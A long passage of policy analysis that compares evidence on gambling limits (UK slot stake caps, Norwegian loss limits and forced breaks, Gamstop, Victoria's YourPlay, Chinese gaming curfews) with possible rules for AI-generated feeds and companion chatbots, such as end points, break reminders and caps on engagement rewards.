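Before 2025, Britain had no legal limit on online slot stakes. DCMS knew of a company that accepted £500 a spin. With a 5 per cent house edge and the fastest legal speed, a player staking that much would lose £36,000 an hour on average. Since 9 April 2025 the maximum has been £5 a spin, and since 21 May 2025 it has been £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

High stakes are much more common among people whom gambling companies consider at risk. In data from April 2021, players flagged as medium or high risk made up 2.4 per cent of all players but placed 37.4 per cent of bets above £10. Even so, 87 per cent of the bets from high-risk accounts were below £2, so a £5 cap doesn't affect most of their bets. DCMS considered setting a different limit for each customer according to risk, but rejected the idea partly because companies calculate risk in different ways, and partly because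 it didn't trust data on people's play to identify everyone who was being harmed.

The table compares the last three months before the caps with the same months a year later. It uses the monthly figures in the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026 (published May 2026)*, which cover about 70 per cent of the online market.

| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 | Change |
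|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £689 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Active accounts in an average month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Sessions | 172 million | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | −2 minutes |

Revenue and spins had been even higher in the previous quarter, at £788 million and 25.7 billion. Both were new peaks for the third quarter in a row, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026). Online casinos, which get most of their revenue from slots, took £1.61 billion between April and June 2026, up from £1.49 billion in the previous three months (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall*).

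Some companies changed how they measure a session during the year, so the fall in long sessions may not reflect a change in how people play. If a company starts counting a visit with a short break as two sessions, the number of sessions goes up, and the average length and the number of long sessions go down, even if everyone plays as before.

One way around this is to estimate total time played by multiplying the number of sessions by their average length. This gives 2.92 billion minutes in early 2025 and 3.04 billion in early 2026, a rise of about 4 per cent. The Commission rounds average lengths to whole minutes, so the true change could be from a fall of 2 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent. Either way, people don't seem to have spent much less time on slots.

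The growth in revenue breaks down into three parts:

- Active accounts rose by 5.9 per cent.
- Spins per account rose by 1.2 per cent.
- The average loss per spin rose by 4.7 per cent, from 2.94p to 3.08p.

Surprisingly, the average loss per spin rose after the government capped stakes. People who had made small bets may have started betting more, or the games may have kept a larger share of each bet. Inflation and luck could also have contributed. There is a partial precedent. After the gambling company Flutter introduced its own £10 limit in 2021, bets between £5 and £10 became more common, and Flutter estimated that it lost only about a quarter of the revenue it had earned from bets above £10.

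None of this shows that the caps failed. According to DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024), only 0.06 per cent of more than 70 billion spins in 2022–23 had a stake above £5. If those roughly 42 million spins had an average stake of £20 and a house edge of 5 per cent, they would have brought in about £42 million a year, in a market where slots earned £3 billion in 2021–22. Even a cap that worked perfectly would barely affect total revenue, although it could still save a few people from ruinous losses.

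To find out whether it did, researchers would need to follow people who used to bet more than £5 and see how much they lose now. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the caps with surveys, interviews, diaries and data from gambling companies. *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026) said NatCen's report was due by the end of 2026. The report was not among the newest releases on the Gambling Commission's *Statistics and research* page in early December.

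### Sydney, betting terminals and Norway

Elsewhere, researchers and governments have tested larger changes. In a 2001 trial, Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker put modified machines in Sydney gambling venues. DCMS reports that cutting the maximum stake from $10 to $1 appeared to make people with gambling problems play for less time and spend less money, while other players enjoyed the machines only slightly less. In a 2005 study, Sharpe's team also found shorter sessions, fewer bets and smaller losses with a $1 limit.

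Sessions were shorter even though the formula alone would predict longer ones, since someone who bets a tenth as much can play about ten times as long with the same money. Perhaps high stakes hold attention by making play more exciting or by offering a quick way to win back losses. But players could also have left the modified machine for an ordinary one nearby, which would shorten their sessions on it without reducing their gambling. The researchers couldn't fully account for this.

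Slowing the machines has weaker support, because the largest experiment that Harris and Griffiths reviewed found no significant effect on playing time or losses. The evidence for limiting stakes is stronger, but a free feed has no stakes to limit.

Britain's experience with fixed-odds betting terminals shows how much the strictness of a limit matters. These betting-shop machines once accepted up to £100 a play. In April 2015, the government began requiring people to identify themselves or ask staff before betting more than £50. Bets between £50 and £100 became less than half as frequent. But people placed more bets just below £50, and the extra money staked there offset the fall in the amount staked above £50. Sessions were also 4.3 per cent longer than expected from the earlier trend.

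In April 2019, the government cut the maximum stake on these machines to £2. Their revenue fell by £1.16 billion, or 99 per cent, and companies withdrew most of the machines. Revenue from all gaming machines fell by 29 per cent. DCMS found that a similar type of machine earned more afterwards, but not enough to replace the lost revenue. Online gambling grew too, but it was already growing before the cut. Most of the money therefore doesn't seem to have moved to other forms of gambling. The effect on harm is less clear, because Covid closed the betting shops less than a year later.

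Norway went further by removing its slot machines in 2007. A state-owned company later introduced replacements with stricter controls. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* uses national surveys to show that the share of people who gambled at all fell most steeply between 2005 and 2007, the period of the changes to slot machines. This fall suggests that some people who lost access to slot machines did not take up another form of gambling.

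Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark, so something other than the ban may have contributed to Norway's decline. But the fall in Sweden was more gradual, and gambling became more common in Finland and Iceland over roughly the same years. So Norway's sharp drop at the time of the changes is reasonable evidence that they worked, at least for a while. Slot machine gambling later increased again. The surveys measured how many people gambled, not whether those who continued spent more on other games.

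A smaller Norwegian rule is more relevant to feeds. The year before the removal, Norway had banned banknote acceptors on slot machines. The ban made it more tedious to feed in money but didn't change the odds or the speed of the reels. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a research review, describes two studies of teenagers by Hansen and Rossow. After the ban, the teenagers gambled less often and their gambling problems declined. The proportion who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. A small inconvenience may therefore discourage the heaviest users most, because they encounter it most often.

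Reducing the number of machines doesn't always help. The same review reports that gambling revenue went up when South Australia restricted how many machines a venue could have. One possible reason is that many machines had been idle, so players could still find one whenever they wanted.

### Minimum intervals

With no stake to lose, slowing a free feed helps only if people leave sooner. If the chance of leaving after each video stays the same throughout, then:

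average session = (length of video + gap) ÷ chance of leaving after each video

Suppose each video lasts 30 seconds and the viewer has a 3 per cent chance of leaving after each one. The average session is then 30 ÷ 0.03 = 1,000 seconds, or 16 minutes and 40 seconds. The table shows what happens if a regulator requires a gap between videos.

| Gap | Average session if the chance of leaving stays at 3% | Chance of leaving that keeps the session at 16 min 40 s |
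|---|---|---|
| None | 16 min 40 s | 3.0% |
| 3 seconds | 18 min 20 s | 3.3% |
| 10 seconds | 22 min 13 s | 4.0% |
| 30 seconds | 33 min 20 s | 6.0% |

A three-second gap would shorten sessions only if it raised the chance of leaving to more than 3.3 per cent. The gap might do that by breaking the viewer's absorption, but the gambling research gives little reason to expect it. In the experiments described earlier, a three-second pause didn't restore gamblers' self-control, and people played roulette for longer when the game was slower.

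With a gap between videos, people would see fewer advertisements an hour. If videos last 30 seconds, a three-second gap cuts the number watched in an hour from 120 to 109. If one in ten is an advertisement, the viewer sees about 11 instead of 12. That could slightly reduce impulse buying, but it would also give the company a reason to show more advertisements or keep people watching longer.

A minimum interval would be easy to avoid with generated content. British law can define a slot's "game cycle" precisely, because it starts when the player presses the button and ends when the game settles the bet. Video has no such natural unit. If the law required a gap between videos, a generator could join ten short stories into one five-minute video. A regulator could instead limit the pace within videos, for instance with a minimum time between cuts, but this would also affect music videos and sports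 highlights. For chatbots, a compulsory delay before each reply would mostly annoy people who use them for work.

### Autoplay bans

A ban on autoplay is a better candidate. Even in gambling, its effect doesn't depend on money. It works by making the player choose each spin, and a player who presses the button promptly can still play at the maximum speed. The British assessment can't show how much the ban contributed, because several other features were removed at the same time. The best evidence comes from the experiment in which people watched less Netflix after researchers turned autoplay off.

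Banning autoplay would change less in a short-video feed, where people already swipe to reach the next video. A regulator could also require them to tap to start each video, but this rule, too, depends on videos ending. A system that generates a story while someone watches could extend it indefinitely, so the viewer would never have to choose whether to continue. A ban would therefore need to specify how long anything can play before it stops and the viewer has to choose.

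### End points

A regulator could also require a feed to stop after a certain amount of material, so that the viewer would have to do something deliberate, such as reopening the app, to get more. This would replace infinite scroll, one of the TikTok features that the European Union has challenged.

The limit should be in minutes rather than videos, because a company could respond to a limit of 40 videos by generating longer ones. Forty 30-second videos last 20 minutes, but 40 three-minute videos last two hours.

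The £50 rule for betting terminals is the closest precedent, since people could also pass that limit with some effort. More than half of the high bets disappeared, so a modest obstacle can change behaviour considerably. But people also adapted, and bets bunched just below £50. Viewers might likewise get used to reopening the app every 20 minutes without thinking. A generator trained to make them more likely to reopen it could learn to put a cliffhanger just before each end point. The company could make this harder by varying the timing of end points so that the generator couldn't predict them.

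End points would also have to apply to competing services. DCMS rejected voluntary stake limits partly because online gamblers have three accounts on average and can easily switch to a company with higher limits. Switching between free apps is even easier, and people who left Facebook in the 2020 experiment spent most of the time they saved on other apps.

### Session totals

A display of time spent is the easiest rule to transfer. A feed could keep a line such as "42 minutes, 74 videos" on the screen. It would have no equivalent of the amount won or lost, which is the more alarming number for many gamblers. Britain's experience suggests the effect would be small, because neither players' reported awareness nor their control over their time improved.

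Showing people their total time may help more with feeds than with slot machines if viewers underestimate their time by more than slot players do. A company could check by asking people to guess how long they had been watching before showing them the answer. If most guesses were close, people would learn little from seeing the total.

Britain is nevertheless extending this approach. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* that new higher-stake machines in venues will have to show players whether they are ahead or behind, and must not have turbo or slam-stop features. Existing machines are exempt. A rule for feeds wouldn't need such an exemption, because a company can update its app for everyone at once, though it can add a way around the rule just as quickly.

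### Limits on what a system may optimise

A system could replace a banned feature with another that has the same effect, so a regulator could restrict the system's engagement objective instead. Gambling law has no direct precedent for this, although the bans on adaptive odds also limit how a game may use information about its players.

The closest equivalent of a stake cap would be a limit on the credit the system can earn from each person per day. For example, a company could train its system on viewing time but count no more than 30 minutes per person each day. The table shows how much credit a new version would then earn if it made two people watch for longer.

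| | Daily viewing before | Daily viewing after | Extra credit without a cap | Extra credit with a 30-minute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light viewer | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Heavy viewer | 120 minutes | 180 minutes | 60 | 0 |

Without the cap, the system gains 12 times as much from the heavy viewer as from the light one. The cap removes any gain from keeping the heavy viewer for another hour. The system could still learn to make better videos for people who watch a little, and anyone could keep watching after 30 minutes.

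The cap wouldn't reward the system for reducing heavy viewing. A technique learned on light viewers, such as ending every video with a cliffhanger, would still work on heavy ones. Other parts of the reward could also still favor longer viewing. Kuaishou's formula, for example, includes engagement estimates from its other models, so capping recorded viewing time but not those estimates would change very little. Advertising revenue raises the same problem, because people who watch longer usually see more advertisements.

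The hardest part to regulate is what happens after training. Companies routinely test several versions of a system and release the one that performs best. If a company trained ten versions with the cap and then chose the one with the longest total viewing time, it would still be optimising for viewing time. So the limit would have to cover how the company chooses between versions, and an inspector would need to see its test results as well as the training formula.

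## Limits on the user: time caps, breaks, warnings and self-exclusion

A regulator can also limit how much each person uses a product without changing the product. Gambling researchers use the term "pre-commitment" for a limit that someone sets before playing. A voluntary limit applies only to players who ask for one, a default limit applies unless the player changes it, and a mandatory limit applies to everyone who plays. A binding limit stops play when the player reaches it, while a non-binding one only triggers a message.

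These choices decide most of the results, because a limit can't help people it doesn't cover:

reduction in total gambling = share of gambling covered × reduction within that share

*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that 1.31 per cent of almost 50,000 gamblers chose to set a limit. If those who set limits would otherwise have gambled as much as everyone else, and the limits halved their gambling, total gambling would fall by about 0.66 per cent. Reminders lead only a few more people to set limits. In a trial with about 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites, 0.71 per cent of people who received a message set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08 per cent of those who didn't.

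Voluntary limits can be more popular than this. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) cites an overview in which uptake ranged from about 1 to 90 per cent. Most people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment also kept limits on their phone use, but they had help setting them up.

### YourPlay in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria launched a voluntary system called YourPlay in December 2015. Players could use a card on any poker machine in the state to track their spending and set limits on money or time, but they could keep playing after reaching a limit. At the launch, the government cited a study in which one in three players said they would use such a system (Premier of Victoria, *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide*, 2015).

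Very few gamblers used YourPlay. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that sessions with a card accounted for 0.01 per cent of the money staked in hotels and clubs in 2017–18, or one dollar in every 10,000. The technology worked well, but venues did little to promote it. Researchers posing as customers tried to join 157 times, and 119 times they got either no card or one that didn't work. Staff actively discouraged them on ten visits.

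Venues earn less if players stick to a limit, so they had little reason to make YourPlay succeed. Players' lack of interest may also have contributed, but voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached 0.8 to 13 per cent of turnover. Only 24 to 29 per cent of YourPlay's users said it made keeping to their limits easier.

Victoria has required people to register and set limits to use the machines at Melbourne's Crown Casino since 14 December 2023, according to VGCCC's *Setting limits with YourPlay*. CathNews reports that losses on the casino's machines have fallen. Some players may have moved to nearby pubs and clubs, where the rule didn't apply, so the fall doesn't show how much less they gambled overall.

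Extending the system across the state has been slow. Parliament passed the necessary law in May 2025, and Club Management reported plans for a three-month trial in 43 venues starting that September. In Canberra, a bill introduced in October 2026 would require every poker machine player to have a verified account and a loss limit, according to *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues* (Tupikova, 2026).

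### Norway's loss limits

Norway has more experience with mandatory limits. In 2016, its state gambling company Norsk Tipping began requiring all customers to set a monthly loss limit of no more than 20,000 kroner, about €1,700. Online casino games now have a lower cap of 7,500 kroner a month.

Norsk Rikstoto, which runs horse race betting, had to follow in 2021. It set a default limit of 5,000 kroner for anyone who didn't choose one. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) compared the limits of 104,413 customers in 2021 with their gambling in 2023.

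| Monthly limit in 2021 | Share of customers | Average loss in 2023 | Moderate or high risk in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 kroner, chosen | 67.1% | 3,063 kroner | 2.0% |
| 5,000 kroner, by default | 15.1% | 4,447 kroner | 4.4% |
| 5,001 to 12,000 kroner | 6.6% | 17,338 kroner | 20.2% |
| 12,001 to 20,000 kroner | 11.0% | 40,173 kroner | 46.0% |

The losses are for the whole year, while the limits are monthly. People with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner lost about 3,350 kroner a month on average, far below their limits, so most of these limits probably did little to restrain gambling in a typical month. High limits were mainly a sign that someone already gambled heavily. However, the company's risk scores also took changes in limits into account, so the last column is partly circular.

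A low enough monthly cap stops some gamblers, but some of them return as soon as it resets. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) report a jump in long sessions at Norsk Tipping on 1 May 2020, which they attribute partly to heavy gamblers who had used up April's allowance and came back when the new month began.

National surveys don't show whether the caps reduced harm. Moderate-risk gamblers made up 2.3 per cent of Norwegians in 2015, 3.1 per cent in 2019, after the first cap, and 2.3 per cent in 2022.

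Few Norwegian gamblers seem to have moved to other companies after reaching their limits. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers in which very few said they had. Norway's regulator estimates that 2.6 per cent of gamblers used unlicensed foreign companies in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*. But Norway has a state gambling monopoly and blocks payments to foreign gambling sites, so switching companies is harder there than switching between free apps.

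### Breaks and cravings

Norsk Tipping also interrupts people who have gambled online for an hour. In 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned 21,129 of its players to breaks of different lengths and measured how long they stayed away after the breaks ended.

| Forced break | Median extra time away | A quarter stayed away for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
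| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

A 90-second break barely interrupted players, while a 15-minute break gave them time to find something else to do. Longer breaks didn't lead players to bet more when they returned. Telling players how much they had won or lost that day didn't significantly change how long they stayed away.

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of longer breaks mostly disappeared when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. It lasted mainly among people who had received many long breaks. The breaks interrupted play but did little to teach people to stop by themselves. Norway now requires a 15-minute break after each hour of online casino play.

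In a laboratory experiment, breaks increased the wish to play. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had 141 students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then take no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The longer the break, the stronger the craving. Perhaps eight minutes was long enough to miss the game but too short to lose interest. However, the students weren't playing for real money, and there was no sign of a similar effect in the Norwegian gamblers' bets. In another experiment, online gamblers who had to stay away for seven days reported less craving, though their gambling habits didn't change in the short term.

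A compulsory 15-minute break is the most promising of these rules for a video feed, because the viewer is losing time and the break takes up time that could have been spent watching. Norsk Tipping's players couldn't avoid the break by opening another session, but a break in one app, like an end point, would do little if the viewer could open another app.

### Warnings that interrupt play

Warnings have worked less well than long breaks. In one experiment covered by *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, messages asking players to think about their gambling slowed their betting during losing streaks but led them to place larger bets. In another, a quiz about how much people had spent improved their estimates but did not reduce their spending.

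More specific messages worked better. Players who had completed 1,000 games in an hour had shorter sessions if a message told them that very few others played so many. In Norway, a gambling company telephoned or wrote to a random selection of its top 5 per cent of spenders, and these customers reported larger reductions in gambling over the following year than similar customers it didn't contact. A feed could tell someone, "You watched more this week than 95 per cent of users", but a viewer who only wants to know what happens next would swipe the message away.

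### Self-exclusion and Gamstop

Self-exclusion lets people ban themselves from gambling. In Britain, people can join Gamstop, a free national register, for six months, a year or five years. Since March 2020, every company with a British licence for online gambling has had to take part. The companies check customers' names, dates of birth and other details against the register and refuse anyone on it. More than half a million people have signed up.

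One Gamstop registration covers every licensed company. A limit set at one company doesn't stop someone from continuing with another, as the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Online gambling and limit setting* points out. Germany addresses this with a central file that enforces a monthly deposit limit, normally €1,000, across companies. Gamstop doesn't cover unlicensed sites, some of which advertise themselves as "not on Gamstop".

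People often gamble less after excluding themselves, but they tend to sign up when things are going badly and might have improved anyway. Breaches are common. In one scheme covering several venues, about a third of people gambled at a venue they had chosen to avoid. Short exclusions seem to help heavy gamblers least. A year after their exclusions ended, online poker players generally spent less than similar players who hadn't excluded themselves, but heavy gamblers who had chosen exclusions of less than three months spent about as much as similar players who hadn't.

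### Gaming limits in China and South Korea

China has tested mandatory time limits on a much larger scale. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021, the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and holidays, as TechSpot describes.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 rule using data on more than 7 billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many game developers use. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*. An account was 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play after the rule began, an increase below the threshold the researchers had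 set in advance for a change that mattered.

The study's main weakness is that its data didn't include players' ages. If children held a fifth of the heavily used accounts, a rule that stopped all of them from playing would reduce heavy play by only 20 per cent, and a smaller effect could be hidden by changes in how much adults played. The study shows that heavy gaming didn't fall overall, but not how many children obeyed the rule.

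Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, studied young people themselves and found that most complied with the stricter 2021 rule and played less. But they may have spent the freed time on screens anyway. Short videos are an obvious substitute for games, and a generated feed would be another.

In 2011, South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 am. An evaluation by Changjun Lee, Hongbum Kim and Ahreum Hong (2017) found that the effects on internet addiction and sleep were too small to matter in practice. Children could log in with a parent's identity number, and the ban didn't cover most mobile games, which became more popular. In 2021, Microsoft restricted a version of Minecraft to adults in South Korea instead of building a separate system to comply. The public reaction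 added to the pressure for repeal, and the ban ended in January 2022. Parents can still ask game companies to block their children at chosen times.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reach it can enter a passcode and keep watching. The following year, faulty redactions in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky exposed internal documents about the feature. In TikTok's test, average use had fallen from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

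That is a reduction of 1.4 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. The difference fits the evidence from gambling. People in the experiment chose their own limits, and most couldn't override them immediately, whereas TikTok chose the limit and made it easy to pass.

The documents also showed that TikTok judged the feature partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok accused Kentucky of quoting its documents misleadingly, but 107 minutes of use a day is still a poor result for a 60-minute limit.

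### Break reminders for chatbots

California was early to require break reminders for AI. Its governor approved SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human (California Legislature, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). It doesn't have to stop the conversation, and the law doesn't require break reminders for adults.

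A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging greater use. In July 2025, the bill still targeted strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating people emotionally. The final law kept the reminders but dropped these limits on the product.

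New York requires companion chatbots to tell people of any age, at the start and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. Unlike California's notice, New York's doesn't have to suggest a break.

China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft called for services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to offer a mode for minors with time limits. Companies would have to switch suspected minors into that mode and let them appeal.

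A reminder that arrives so late will miss most conversations. Suppose that a person is equally likely to leave at any moment, so that sessions have an average length of m minutes. The share that reach T minutes is then:

e^(−T/m)

The same formula gives the share of total time that falls after T. A single reminder at T could save at most that share, and only if everyone stopped as soon as they saw it.

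| Time of reminder | Largest possible saving if sessions average 30 minutes | Largest possible saving if sessions average 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 37% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 14% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 37% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 22% |

Real sessions vary more than this, but California's reminder would appear only in very long conversations. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. People who talk to an AI companion for whole evenings would see the reminder, but the gambling evidence gives little reason to expect many of them to stop.

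Some American states have tried daily limits for minors instead. A Virginia law, due to take effect in January 2026, sets a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for users under 16. Parents can raise or lower the limit. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech. Because the limit applies to each app separately, a teenager with four apps could watch for four hours. The law covers services that connect users with each other, so it would generally not apply to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

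### Identity, privacy and switching

Gamstop works because gambling companies need a licence and must know who their customers are. Most AI services need no equivalent licence, and many let people sign up with just an email address. California's extra duties for minors apply only when the company "knows" a user's age, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and a company that doesn't ask may never find out.

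A regulator could introduce limits at several levels.

| Where the limit applies | What it needs to know | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| One account | How long the account is active | Open a second account |
| One phone or computer | Which apps are in use | Use another device |
| All participating companies | Who each person is | Use a company that doesn't participate |

A national self-exclusion register would offer the most protection, but it would also collect the most sensitive data. A list of people who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot could reveal loneliness or mental illness, and companies would have to check every user's identity to find the people on it. For gambling, Tasmania plans to go as far as compulsory facial recognition to keep self-excluded people out of venues, the Tasmanian Times (2026) reports.

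Limits set on a device intrude much less on privacy, because the phone can count the minutes without sending anyone's name to an AI company. Phones already have such limits for individual apps. A stronger version could combine all feeds and companion chatbots into one daily total and delay any increase by 24 hours, as the European Commission has advised for gambling limits. Someone determined to continue could still switch to a laptop or run a downloaded model that no company controls, but people who want help keeping to their own limit have less reason to look for a way around it.

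Self-exclusion would also need to cover a particular use rather than everything a company offers. A gambler who leaves a casino site loses only gambling, but someone who excluded themselves from a general chatbot to stop using it as a companion at night might also lose a tool they need for work. A company could offer to block personal conversations or late-night use. The first option would require software to detect personal conversations, and either might cut off someone who urgently needed to talk.

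### Who has to do the work

Marionneau and colleagues argue that emphasising individual responsibility can stigmatise gamblers and draw attention away from more effective changes to the system. The same criticism applies to feeds, because a company can train a system to hold people's attention, add a reminder to take a break, and then treat what follows as the user's choice. California's law moved towards relying on individual responsibility when its limits on engagement tactics were removed and the reminders were kept.

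The argument is strongest against voluntary tools and weak prompts, which require people to resist a product when they find it hardest. With a binding limit, they decide once, in advance. Different people can also choose different limits, which a rule about the product can't easily allow. Heirene and Wohl (2025) want more people to use voluntary gambling tools until mandatory limits become widespread, so it is possible to support these tools and stronger rules too.

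A regulator could also make companies responsible for whether their tools work. It could require a company to test a prompt on a random half of users and publish the change in time spent, including among the heaviest users, before counting the prompt as a safety measure. TikTok had already tested its prompt, but the public learned of the minute-and-a-half drop in use only because of faulty redactions in a court document.

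## Licensing, product testing and liability

Gambling companies obey stake and speed limits largely because a regulator can take away their licences. Most services that generate videos or conversation need no licence, so regulators and courts are using consumer law, platform law and negligence claims instead. These mostly apply after a product has reached the public, whereas gambling regulators start before its release.

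### How gambling licensing works

In Great Britain, it is a crime to offer gambling without a licence from the Gambling Commission. The Commission can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it, and can fine the holder. The threat of losing a licence works only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. In 2023, William Hill's businesses paid £19.2 million for failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks. The Commission said it had seriously considered suspending the company's licence, but William Hill kept operating.

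An approved laboratory must test a new online slot before its release. It checks the random number generator, the rules and the return to player. On the Gambling Commission's example machine with a 90 per cent return, payouts vary so much that the standard deviation of a single play is about 17 times the stake. The margin of error on the measured return after n simulated plays is therefore roughly:

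1.96 × 17 / √n

| Simulated plays | 95 per cent margin of error on the return |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±33 percentage points |
| 1 million | ±3.3 percentage points |
| 100 million | ±0.33 percentage points |

A computer can easily simulate 100 million plays, and the laboratory can also calculate the game's return from the reel map and pay table. Both methods work only if the game stays the same during the test and gives everyone the same odds. They measure only whether the game is fair, not how absorbing it is.

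After release, companies must look for signs of harm, such as sudden increases in spending, and act on them. They must also know who their customers are and be willing to give up revenue from some of the most profitable ones. In the William Hill case, these safeguards failed badly even though the warning signs were obvious.

Licensed companies must also report data, which the Gambling Commission relies on. The Commission had trouble assessing the 2025 stake caps because some companies had changed how they counted sessions. A regulator with access to the raw records could count sessions the same way for every company.

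Since April 2025, British gambling companies have also paid a compulsory levy, which replaced voluntary donations. Online companies pay 1.1 per cent of what they win from customers. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with half for treatment, 30 per cent for prevention and 20 per cent for research. A company can no longer withdraw its money from researchers whose results it dislikes. However, the levy still depends on gambling revenue, so a policy that greatly reduced gambling would reduce the money for treating people already harmed.

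Regulators can struggle to license a product that changes. Football Index, a British betting site, let customers buy "shares" in footballers, which were legally bets. When it collapsed in March 2021, customers had about £124 million in open bets. An independent review by the barrister Malcolm Sheehan found that the company hadn't properly explained the product in its licence application or properly reported later changes, and that the Gambling Commission had been too slow to respond. An AI feed retrained every day would change far more often than Football Index did.

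Unlicensed gambling sites also weaken regulation. Regulators can make them harder to use by blocking payments or web addresses, but neither measure would work against a downloaded AI model.

### Loot boxes and the limits of gambling law

A loot box is a random reward in a video game, such as a pack that might contain a rare player or weapon. In 2018, the Belgian Gaming Commission decided that loot boxes bought with real money were gambling under existing law. Companies that sold them without a gambling licence risked criminal prosecution, so the decision amounted to a ban. Some large companies complied. In Belgium, Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency used to buy packs in its FIFA football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games.

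*Breaking Ban* (2023), by the video game law researcher Leon Xiao, examined how well Belgium's loot box ban was working. Of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022, 82 still made money from random rewards. An earlier study by Xiao and colleagues had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 in the United Kingdom, which had no ban. The difference of five games could easily be chance, and there was no sign that the ban had made loot boxes rare. Xiao also found that players could easily get around the restrictions in games that had complied.

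The Belgian regulator found a legal basis for a ban but didn't enforce it across the market. Companies that obeyed lost revenue, while many others ignored the ban and kept selling. Gambling law would have the same problem with AI feeds unless someone regularly checked thousands of services.

Licensing AI feeds as gambling would also be harder to justify in law. In 2022, the highest Dutch administrative court overturned a €10 million penalty against Electronic Arts because it considered FIFA packs part of a larger game of skill, not a separate game of chance. A free feed is even further from the usual definition of gambling because it has neither a stake nor a cash prize.

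The European Commission now proposes to regulate loot boxes through consumer law, which avoids the question of whether they are gambling. Petrov (2026) writes in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that the Digital Fairness Act would ban paid loot boxes for players under 18. Adults could still buy them, but games would have to show the odds and let players switch loot boxes off entirely. Two industry groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They read it as treating every game rated below 18 as aimed at children.

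### The European Union's findings against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform doesn't need permission to release a new feed, but the Commission can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, which it said rewards people with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

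On 6 November, the Commission issued preliminary findings about the recommender itself. It said TikTok's "For You" feed responds to interest in a subject by showing more of it, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and argued that the repetition caused the harm. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials also found TikTok's remedies ineffective, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

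The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what people explicitly say they want and stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos. This comes much closer to regulating an engagement objective than any of the gambling rules do. But explicit signals can mislead too, because someone who likes a sad video to support its creator may not want many more like it. As with a cap on training rewards, the change would achieve little if TikTok still used viewing time to choose between new versions of its feed.

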